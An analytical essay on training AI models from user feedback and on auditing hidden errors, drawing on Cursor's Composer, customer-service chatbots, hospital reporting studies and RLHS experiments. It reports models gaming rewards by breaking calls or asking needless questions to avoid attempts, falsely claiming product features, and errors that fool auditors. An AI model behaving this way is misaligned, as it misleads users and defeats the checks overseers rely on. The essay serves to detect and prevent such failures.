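Under the original rules, an attempt is the best choice only on the easy task. Counting broken calls as failures stops the model from using them to avoid an attempt, but asking is still better on the hard task, where it earns 0 and an attempt earns −0.4 on average. After both repairs, the model does best by attempting the easy and hard tasks and asking only about the ambiguous one.

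Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but training could produce the same result without the model planning it. Suppose the model accidentally breaks 5% of its calls on hard tasks. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues studied, an optimization strength of 5 would raise that share to 28% under the original rule, because training discourages honest attempts but not broken calls. Under the corrected rule, the share would drop to about 0.3%.

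Under the repaired rules, the model attempts the hard task even though users will reject its edit 70% of the time and many would rather hear that it can't do the job. An honest admission that it can't would need its own score. If that score were −0.2, the model would do best to attempt an edit only when its chance of success was above 40%. A higher score would make it give up too easily, and a lower one would encourage it to bluff.

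In the table, the reason to avoid an edit disappears once the chance of success passes 50%. Cursor's incentive never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but don't describe it. A reward that compares each edit with the average edit would have this effect. Suppose the model gets equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average is 60%, so it learns to avoid the 20% and 40% tasks. The remaining tasks average 80%, so it learns to avoid the 60% tasks too, and so on until it edits only when it is certain to succeed.

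### Whether live users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data or turns it into rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are less forgiving. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition makes the model better, and each attempted hack alerts the company to a flaw in its training system.

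The last part of this argument is circular, since the worry is that the reward doesn't capture what users want. Cursor's own two cases also fit the argument poorly. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the annoyance could not affect the reward. Monitoring the editing rate exposed the excessive questions, and a developer could do the same in a simulation.

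The argument works better as a claim about coding. Programmers can run the code, and Cursor usually gets their feedback within an hour of an edit, so a model gains little by pretending that broken code works. In both failures that Cursor describes, the model avoided producing anything for the user to judge, rather than fooling the user.

Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection, but they may miss a slow decline. If each update cut the editing rate by only 0.5% and Cursor released one every five hours, the rate would halve in a month, even though each version would look almost identical to the last.

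### Composer's results in the A/B test

Cursor reports that live training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures in an A/B test. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error.

The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups doesn't by itself show that Composer made fewer errors. Faster responses may have left people less irritated. Composer asking more questions could also account for the whole fall. Suppose users send a dissatisfied follow-up after 10% of edits but only 2% of questions. If questions rose from 5% to 9% of Composer's turns, dissatisfied follow-ups would fall by about 3% even if the edits were no better.

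The rise in persisting edits is stronger evidence, since a programmer who finds that code doesn't work will usually remove or rewrite it. But if Cursor measures persisting edits as a share of edits made, avoidance can raise this figure too. Suppose a model gets 80 easy tasks, where 90% of its edits persist, and 20 hard ones, where half do. If it attempts them all, 82% of its edits persist. If it avoids five of the hard tasks, the share rises to about 84%, a relative gain of 2%, though users end up with fewer working edits. Cursor could largely settle whether avoidance explains the rise by publishing how often each version made an edit. Even then, some edits would persist only because nobody had found the bugs in them yet.

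Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. It thinks feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. Each missing response will then matter more, and longer tasks have more steps that users may never inspect.

### Customers who give up

Cursor had good reason to close its loopholes, because a coding agent that avoids work is a bad product. In customer service, however, a company can profit when customers stay silent. Companies track the deflection rate, or containment, because they save money on every contact that never reaches a human. The rate is a sensible measure of cost, but it becomes misleading when a company treats every contained contact as a solved problem.

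Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves 400 problems and gives 100 customers a false answer that they believe. Another 150 give up in frustration, and the remaining 350 reach a human. Containment, the share of customers who never reach a human, is 65%, although the bot solved only 40% of the problems. The company then puts the option to reach a person behind two more menus, and 150 of the 350 give up too. Containment rises to 80%, but the bot still solves 40% of the problems.

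Government auditors found this kind of confusion at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose tax collection arm offers a chatbot with preprogrammed answers, followed by a live chat with staff. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that staff closed chats under a single code for "resolved or deflected". The code covered both people who got their answer and people whom staff had sent to another part of the IRS.

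Even by that generous definition, staff resolved only 46% of roughly 636,000 live chats in 2023 and 2024. The IRS left out about 137,000 chats that taxpayers abandoned before reaching anyone, which raises the share to 58%. Abandoned chats tripled between the two years, so excluding them hid the fastest-growing kind of failure. The figures are rough because the system recorded about 22,600 more outcome codes than chats.

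The IRS's chatbot asked two survey questions at the end of sessions that had not been transferred to a human, then thanked people for helping to improve the service. Officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. For 44 of the 53 search terms the auditors tried, the chatbot either did not recognize the term or gave an inadequate response. The IRS had linked its chatbots to a fall in phone calls without doing the analysis to support this.

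The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, asked the agency to measure whether its bots resolve people's problems. The IRS replied that it already surveys bot users, though it may have meant bots other than the one in the audit. In *MSP #3*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service answers that satisfaction surveys alone cannot explain why an interaction failed.

### What software companies charge for as a resolution

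Some suppliers of customer support chatbots charge for each problem the bot resolves. This gives them a stronger reason to improve the answers than a monthly fee does, but it requires a definition of "resolved". Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its support agent, Fin. Under its published terms, Intercom counts a "confirmed resolution" when a customer confirms that the answer helped. If the customer instead "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" after 24 hours and charges the same price.

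Under its terms, Intercom charges when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves. It does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it refunds the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The refund rule does not mention customers who telephone instead or take their business elsewhere.

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that some companies set Fin to collect information before it connects a customer to staff. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying without supplying the information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The request for a person is a complaint, but Intercom records it as a success.

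Intercom charges when a customer leaves after Fin gives an answer, but not when a customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question. Composer could protect its score by asking questions, but Fin cannot earn money that way. The rule instead creates a reason to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers send an ambiguous request. If Fin asks what they mean, 70 reply and it solves 55 of their problems, for which Intercom charges $54.45. If Fin guesses, it solves 30 problems, 40 customers leave with a useless answer, and 30 ask for a person. Intercom then charges for 70 resolutions, or $69.30. Intercom does not say that it trains Fin on billing data, but a team that ran A/B tests and kept the version with the most billable resolutions would choose the one that guesses.

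There is some reason to treat silence as success. Someone who asks how to reset a password rarely writes back to say that it worked, and a supplier paid only for confirmed successes would go unpaid for much good work. But the assumption is easy to forget. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by the company that handles Intercom's billing, claims that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the answer worked. Another Stripe case study does mention that silence counts too. Intercom also admitted, after bosbeest complained on its customer forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that it had wrongly told customers at an event that they would not pay for conversations in which a staff member replied after Fin.

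Zendesk, another supplier of support software, has tightened its definition of a resolution. In an older version of its terms for one chat tool, Zendesk counted a resolution if the bot suggested an article and the customer did not then start a live chat, fill in a contact form or ask for a callback. It later required the customer to click on a suggested article or confirm that the problem was solved.

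Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has waited for 72 hours of silence and then used a language model to judge whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. Only conversations that pass, called "verified" resolutions, count against the customer's allowance; the rest are labelled "contained". This is an improvement, but the model reads only the conversation, so a false refund confirmation followed by three days of silence looks the same as a true one and would probably pass. Zendesk also has a financial interest in lenient judgments.

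### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports the company's claims that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also claimed that the assistant's satisfaction scores were on par with those of human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year.

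In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance customer service agents and said it wanted customers always to have the option of a human. It kept the assistant, though, and did not accept that customers were less happy. That same month it reported that its service costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years while satisfaction held steady, according to Customer Experience Dive. Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the same publication that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated questions.

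Quality could have fallen even though the satisfaction scores matched. Assistants usually take the easy questions and leave the hard ones to human agents. Suppose human agents used to satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 80% of those with hard ones. If the assistant now satisfies 80% on the easy questions and human agents still satisfy 80% on the hard ones, their scores match, although satisfaction on easy questions has fallen ten points. Klarna also says that satisfaction did not drop after the launch, which would answer this concern if the figure covers all its customers. But the figure still depends on who replied to the survey and when.

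The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, because customers who come back usually haven't had their problem solved. But customers who gave up or took a dispute to their bank don't come back either. Siemiatkowski remarked on a decline in quality but gave no figures for it. Klarna's public numbers therefore don't show how many of its customers' problems the assistant solved.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

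Commonwealth Bank of Australia put a voice bot on its inbound customer line in 2025. ITPro reported that at the end of July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

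On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized to the staff. It told the Cootamundra Herald that its initial assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The statement does not mention call volumes, but The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had to concede calls had risen.

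Both claims about calls could be true. If the bot completed 2,000 calls a week, a manager might describe them as 2,000 fewer calls for staff, even if other calls increased or some of the same customers rang again. The bank has not published the figures that would show which of these happened, nor has it admitted that the bot worked badly. The union's members could challenge the claim of fewer calls because they were answering the phones, and a bank that replaced its staff before checking would have lost that evidence.

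### Automated calls to US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, runs a much larger automated service. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), an audit of the agency's figures, found that its national phone line served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. Automation, including a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, handled 35 million of those calls.

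The audit's figures imply that automation accounts for the whole increase. The agency served about 41 million callers the year before, and automation handled roughly 300,000 calls a month, so staff must have dealt with 37 or 38 million, compared with 33 million in the latest year. The comparison is approximate because the agency changed phone systems and for several months counted callers' menu responses instead of calls.

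It is unknown how many of the 35 million got what they needed. The agency counted a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task. A caller who asked a question, received a useless answer and hung up therefore appears to count as served.

The agency also recorded a wait of zero minutes for callers who accepted a callback instead of a long hold, although callbacks took 109 minutes on average. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that the published average for June 2025 was 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presents the same inspector general audit as a vindication. The auditors did find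 the figures accurate under the agency's own definitions, and waits did become shorter during the year.

The agency's most impressive number is that 87% of respondents to its post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. It offers that survey only to people who spoke to an employee, which excludes the 35 million callers handled by automation, more than half of everyone it counted as served.

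## Checking whether fewer complaints mean fewer errors

Hospitals depend on staff to report mistakes, much as companies depend on customers to complain, and a low count can be a bad sign. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes, found more drug errors in well-led hospital units, though she had expected fewer. For six months, trained investigators checked patients' charts, visited daily and collected confidential reports from staff in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. The more highly staff rated their nurse manager and their unit, the more errors the investigators detected (rank correlations of about 0.74).

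Edmondson proposed that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors staff make and on how willing they are to report them. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relation to leadership, which suggests that the well-led units did not simply have more vulnerable patients. The correlation with the nurse manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. Eight units are too few to be sure of that difference, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected.

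Later research partly supports her guess that open teams also make fewer errors. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies, 76% of which found a statistically significant link between a better safety culture and less harm to patients. That percentage doesn't measure how strong the link was. One of the studies, of 62 emergency care units, found no link between safety culture and preventable harm, but units with a better safety culture caught more errors before they caused harm.

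A high count is not necessarily a good sign. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analyzed about 400,000 incident reports that English hospitals filed in 2011. Hospitals that reported more incidents had similar death rates and patient satisfaction to those that reported fewer. Reporting was somewhat more common where staff said the hospital encouraged it and somewhat less common where they said the hospital punished people, but it had no significant relation to whether staff had recently seen an incident. According to the abstract, hospitals with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, but the paper's tables show no significant link between lawsuits and total reports, and they associate more claims per bed with more reported harm. Howell and colleagues advise against judging hospitals by their reporting rates.

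Sometimes a high number of reports does reflect more problems. In a 2026 survey, *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had filed no reports were more likely to rate their workplace's safety culture highly than nurses who had filed more than 21. Since the number of reports or complaints can mislead in either direction, a company has to estimate its errors without relying on complaints.

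### Auditing a random sample

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this for hospitals. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), investigators examined the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found that 299 had suffered harm. They then asked the hospitals about 266 of the harmful events. The hospitals' own reporting systems had missed 49% of these events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly.

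An earlier check, in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget. If actual harm had stayed the same between the two checks, the hospitals' own counts would have risen to between 2.5 and 3.6 times their earlier level. A hospital that looked only at its own count would have thought its care was getting much worse.

A company can run the same check on an AI system in four steps:

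1. Draw a random sample of interactions, whether or not the user complained.
2. Have auditors decide whether each one contains an error, without telling them which system produced it or whether the user complained.
3. Multiply the share with errors by the total number of interactions to estimate the total number of errors.
4. Divide the number of complaints about errors by that estimate to get the reporting rate.

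The table applies these steps to the invented systems from earlier, assuming each handled 10,000 interactions and auditors checked 500 of them without making mistakes.

| | Old system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 500 audited interactions | 50 (10%) | 25 (5%) | 75 (15%) |
| 95% interval for the error rate | 7–13% | 3–7% | 12–18% |
| Estimated errors in 10,000 interactions | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
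| Complaints | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 10% | 3% |

Systems A and B differ by only five complaints, a gap that chance could easily produce. The audit shows a clear difference between them, with intervals that don't overlap. When System A replaced the old system, users reported the same share of errors as before, so complaints halved because errors halved. When System B replaced it, errors rose 50%, but complaints fell because users reported less than a third of the share they used to.

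Someone also has to read the complaints and set aside those about correct answers. In the earlier example, 180 of the old system's 280 complaints were about correct but unwelcome answers, and counting them would give a reporting rate of 28% instead of 10%.

Detecting rare errors takes much larger samples. If a system gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, an audit of 500 has a 61% chance of finding no case. Comparing airlines by fatal accidents presents a similar difficulty. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* (1997), which consultants prepared for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ranks major American airlines by passengers' risk of death over three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked first in each period, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two. The accidents were too rare to distinguish the airlines by safety. Counting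 minor incidents instead did not solve the problem, because the consultants knew of little or no statistical evidence that incidents predicted an airline's accidents.

A company can partly get around this by auditing more of the conversations where serious errors are most likely, such as those about medicines, and then weighting the results to match the actual mix of conversations. This works only if staff can guess where the serious errors are.

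### An audit of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026) published an audit of this kind in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. They removed adversarial and explicit conversations, drew a random sample of 100,000 English ones from the rest, and used AI models to look for failures in each.

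They found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 12% of those failures the user openly showed that something was wrong, in 79% the user gave no sign, and the other 9% were mixed. A company that relied on visible displeasure would therefore have noticed between 12% and 21% of the failures.

The total probably overstates the number of errors. The most common type of hidden failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly with no explanation, but someone who got a good answer may also leave without replying. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were hidden fell to 50%. Intercom may count frustrated customers as satisfied when it bills for conversations in which the customer stops replying, while an audit that treats abrupt endings as failures may count good answers as errors.

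Agreement between auditors can also overstate their reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84) when each judged from a short report listing signals in the conversation, such as a frustrated user or an AI that accepts a correction. But both read the same report, which combined tags from the two of them and a third model. If all three overlooked a false statement, both judges would miss it and still agree. Kappa fell to 0.62 when they judged directly from the conversations. This figure better indicates whether they would recognize the same failures, though neither kappa measures how often they were right.

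To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 single-message conversations with four more recent models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still hidden. The drop is plausible, though Opus was grading some of its own answers. The finding about hidden failures means little, because users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

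A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), showed how much the reporting rate depends on who the users are. An AI model graded how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the failures in the most skilled users' conversations were visible, compared with 12% in the least skilled users'.

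Per 100 conversations, that is about 38 visible failures for the most skilled users and 3 for the least skilled. Suppose a product has only these two groups, and the skilled group's share of conversations falls from 10% to 5% as new users join. Visible failures would drop by 27% and all failures by only 7%, with no change to the model. A company should therefore estimate reporting rates separately for new and experienced users. The real difference between the groups may be smaller, because the grader judged skill partly by whether users pushed back, which also makes failures visible.

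### Planting known errors

Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch a share s of real errors and wrongly flag a share f of correct answers, then a system with error rate e will have this share of its interactions flagged:

flagged share = e × s + (1 − e) × f

If auditors catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, they would flag 5.9% of System A's interactions and 13.7% of System B's. B would then appear to make 2.3 times as many errors as A, when it actually makes three times as many.

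A company can measure s and f by slipping conversations with known answers into the audit. Staff might take a correct booking confirmation and change the date, or take a log in which the booking tool failed and write in a false confirmation. Once the company knows s and f, it can correct the result:

e = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With the figures above, this gives the true rates of 5% and 15%. Planting 50 errors would let us estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points.

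Staff can also plant a fault in the system rather than in the audit. They make the booking tool fail in a test account, ask the assistant for a flight, and check whether it admits the failure. This tests directly for concealment without making any customer miss a flight. Both methods test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. An assistant that had learned to talk customers out of booking, like the one that Williams and colleagues trained with a filter, might pass a test for false confirmations alone.

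### Checking records and later outcomes

A program that checks the assistant's claims against booking and payment records can cover every conversation, not just a sample, and its results don't depend on how convincing the assistant was. Hospitals also found many of their own mistakes by reading records. OR Manager (2025), a trade magazine, reports that manual review of medical records was the most common way hospitals detected the events they did capture.

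Checking records cannot catch errors in advice that leaves no record, or refunds that the company paid but did not owe. It can also miss omissions, such as the nudges away from booking, unless the program starts from the customer's request rather than the assistant's claims.

Some errors appear only weeks later, so a company can follow a random group of customers to find out whether their refunds arrived or they boarded their flights. Some hospitals, for example, explained that they had missed an event because it happened after the patient went home. Customers can miss flights for other reasons, such as traffic, but if the company assigns customers to two versions at random, those reasons should affect both groups about equally. The main drawback is delay. A company that updated its model every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor describes, would release 144 versions during a 30-day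 wait, so it would need to keep some customers on an older version for comparison.

Repeat contacts arrive sooner and take almost no work to count. Salesforce's *How to Measure AI Success Without Losing the Human*, a blog post by a company that sells support software, treats steady satisfaction scores with rising repeat contacts as a warning sign. If 40% of customers who suffer an error contact the company again within a month, and each system also gets 1,000 unrelated repeat contacts, System A would have 1,200 repeat contacts and System B 1,600. That difference is much clearer than 50 complaints against 45. But, as with Klarna's figures, the count leaves out customers who give up, and a company that cannot match a phone call to an earlier chat will miss others.

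### Complaints to an outside body

Customers can also complain to a regulator, an ombudsman or their bank, and the company cannot make those channels harder to find or reclassify the complaints they receive. If complaints inside the company fall while outside complaints per 10,000 interactions hold steady or rise, the company may have made its own channel harder to use.

Most people never complain to an outside body, so outside complaints are few, and they arrive late. They also depend on customers noticing the error, which makes them much better for detecting an obstructed complaint channel than for detecting concealed errors. Their number can also change when the outside body changes its rules or publicity.

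An outside record is much less useful if the company itself files the reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported five. Airlines also reported many of the incidents in the aviation data themselves. An outside record that a company can't influence has to come directly from customers.

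### When auditors cannot recognize the errors

The correction for auditors' mistakes assumes that they catch the same share of each system's errors. Suppose they catch 80% of System A's errors but only 20% of System B's, because B's mistakes look like good answers. They would then flag 4.7% of B's interactions, compared with 5.9% of A's. If the company measured the catch rate with ordinary planted errors and applied 80% to both systems, it would estimate B's error rate at about 3.5% and its reporting rate at 13%. B would look better than A on complaints, audited errors and reporting rate, even though it makes three times as many errors.

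Training on people's approval can produce mistakes that people miss. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more wrong programs after RLHF. Potts and Sudhof's auditors had an advantage over those evaluators because they were far more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models whose conversations they judged. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that relying on this gap makes it harder to monitor the most advanced models in use. A company auditing its own best model may have no stronger model to audit it with.

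Two auditors who work separately can help estimate roughly how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 errors in System B's 500 interactions, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second auditor caught a third of the first one's errors. If the second auditor's 25 errors are also a third of all errors, there are about 75 in total. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low when both auditors tend to miss the same errors. If 20 of the 75 errors are obvious and both auditors miss the other 55, they find the same 20, and the calculation gives a total of 20. This could easily happen with two AI models trained on similar text, or with two people who had the same training.

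Checks against records and later outcomes do not have this weakness, because a convincing message from the assistant doesn't change whether a payment was made. A company can use them to test its auditors on tasks whose results can eventually be verified. If auditors approved many bookings that later turned out not to exist, the company has good reason to doubt their approval of advice that it cannot check. When no record or outcome can show whether an answer was right, as with much personal advice, the company should treat the audited error rate as a minimum, provided that the auditors seldom flag correct answers.

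## Ways to train on user feedback more safely

An audit can detect that a model hides its errors only after the model has learned to do so. Several changes to training could make hiding errors less rewarding. One of them, asking users for ratings after they have seen how things turned out, has direct experimental support.

### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a chat has not used the product yet, so the rating depends on how good they expect the product to be, which the chatbot can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise customers' expectations, whether or not the product meets them. In their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out before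 the rating is given.

They built three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see a table of the features, with some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer also has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

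A score called *true utility* measures how well the customer did:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

In one of their examples, televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K, and the resolution of B ($1,010) is unspecified. If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. The model trained with hindsight recommended C. In another example, no television had 8K. The first model claimed that two of them did, while the second said that none did.

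Suppose the false claim makes the customer 95% sure that B has 8K. The customer then expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, although the real score is −1. A rating at the end of the chat rewards the model based on the expected score of 0.9.

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each setting. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who visited two stores and chose the one with the better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

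| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course settings, where hindsight again raised utility. The improvement carried over slightly to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.50 on tests for made-up facts, against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

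Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people, half with each model. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product, which counted as regret.

| Training | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
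|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two models' ratings after the chat were almost the same, so an A/B test based on them would have found no difference between a model that misled many people and one that mostly did not. Their outcome ratings clearly differed. However, participants spent imaginary money and chose from prewritten questions in only ten scenarios. Real shoppers might check the specifications elsewhere, which would reduce the harm from false claims.

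### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

The simulator does not have to be accurate, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports 20% of the time that a television without 8K has it. A false claim that leads to a purchase then gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, while admitting that nothing suits the customer gets 0. Lying gets a higher average reward only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. In the experiment, training with the smaller simulator still produced positive utility, although it was less accurate than the larger one.

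This protection works only if the conversation can't influence the part of the simulator that decides the outcome. If the simulator treats the chatbot's confident claim about 8K as true, the chatbot can raise the simulator's error rate by making its false claims more convincing. The protection also fails if the simulator and the chatbot contain the same mistake, for example about which medicines are safe to combine. Then, even without any deception, the simulated patient recovers and the bad advice earns a high rating.

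Some outcomes arrive too late or are too complicated to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's comparison of two options gets closer to the true one as the rater sees more of the consequences. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, a comparison after N steps is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. A television either has 8K or does not, so one step is enough. Advice about leaving a job has consequences for years, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of events.

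A customer who learns accurately how a purchase turned out can still be wrong about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A had them for $950 and B had them for $770, but the model trained with hindsight called A the only suitable option. The customer bought A, for a true utility of 0.81, and would have been satisfied on finding that the racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the model's statement was also false. The simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought, so hiding a cheaper one would have done little to lower the model's ratings. Showing the rater all the options would fix this where a complete list exists.

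### Asking real users later

A company can also wait for real outcomes. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asks users for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as an emailed booking confirmation. Over two weeks, BITE recorded 182 conversations by eight people and collected second ratings for 71 of them. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said they revised their ratings because they had checked facts and revisited their options.

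The study is tiny, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but it does show practical drawbacks of waiting to ask for them. The software has to monitor browsing and email to know when to ask, and more than half of the conversations never got a second rating. A company that trained only on conversations with a second rating would learn little about advice that people ignored, or about errors that left no trace in the browser. Late ratings also don't help when people still believe the false thing they were told, like the Claude users who approved of answers that had confirmed their delusions.

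### Long-term satisfaction and returning users

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to rely more on long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that spending less time in the product often means ChatGPT worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

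Measuring whether users come back is better than relying on a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer, because errors have time to surface. Someone who misses a flight because of a false confirmation may not come back. But returning is still an imperfect measure, because people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the last answer did not solve their problem. If one assistant fixes a customer's problem in a single visit and another needs three visits on three days, the second does better on daily returns. Only asking whether the customer finished the task would show that it did worse.

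*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually open account of optimizing for engagement. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper measures *engagement breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures in week-long A/B tests.

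The depth measure can rise when light users leave. If 50 users chat for 60 minutes and 50 for 10 minutes, the average is 35 minutes. If 20 of the light users quit, the remaining users' average rises to about 41 minutes, although total use has fallen. Meta also tracks breadth, which would show the loss. Neither measure separates users who enjoy the chats from those who have come to depend on them.

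Meta's model clearly improved in some ways. Needless refusals to live users fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean that the model became more pleasant to talk to or that it flattered users more. None of the main reply metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures dependence or the quality of personal advice.

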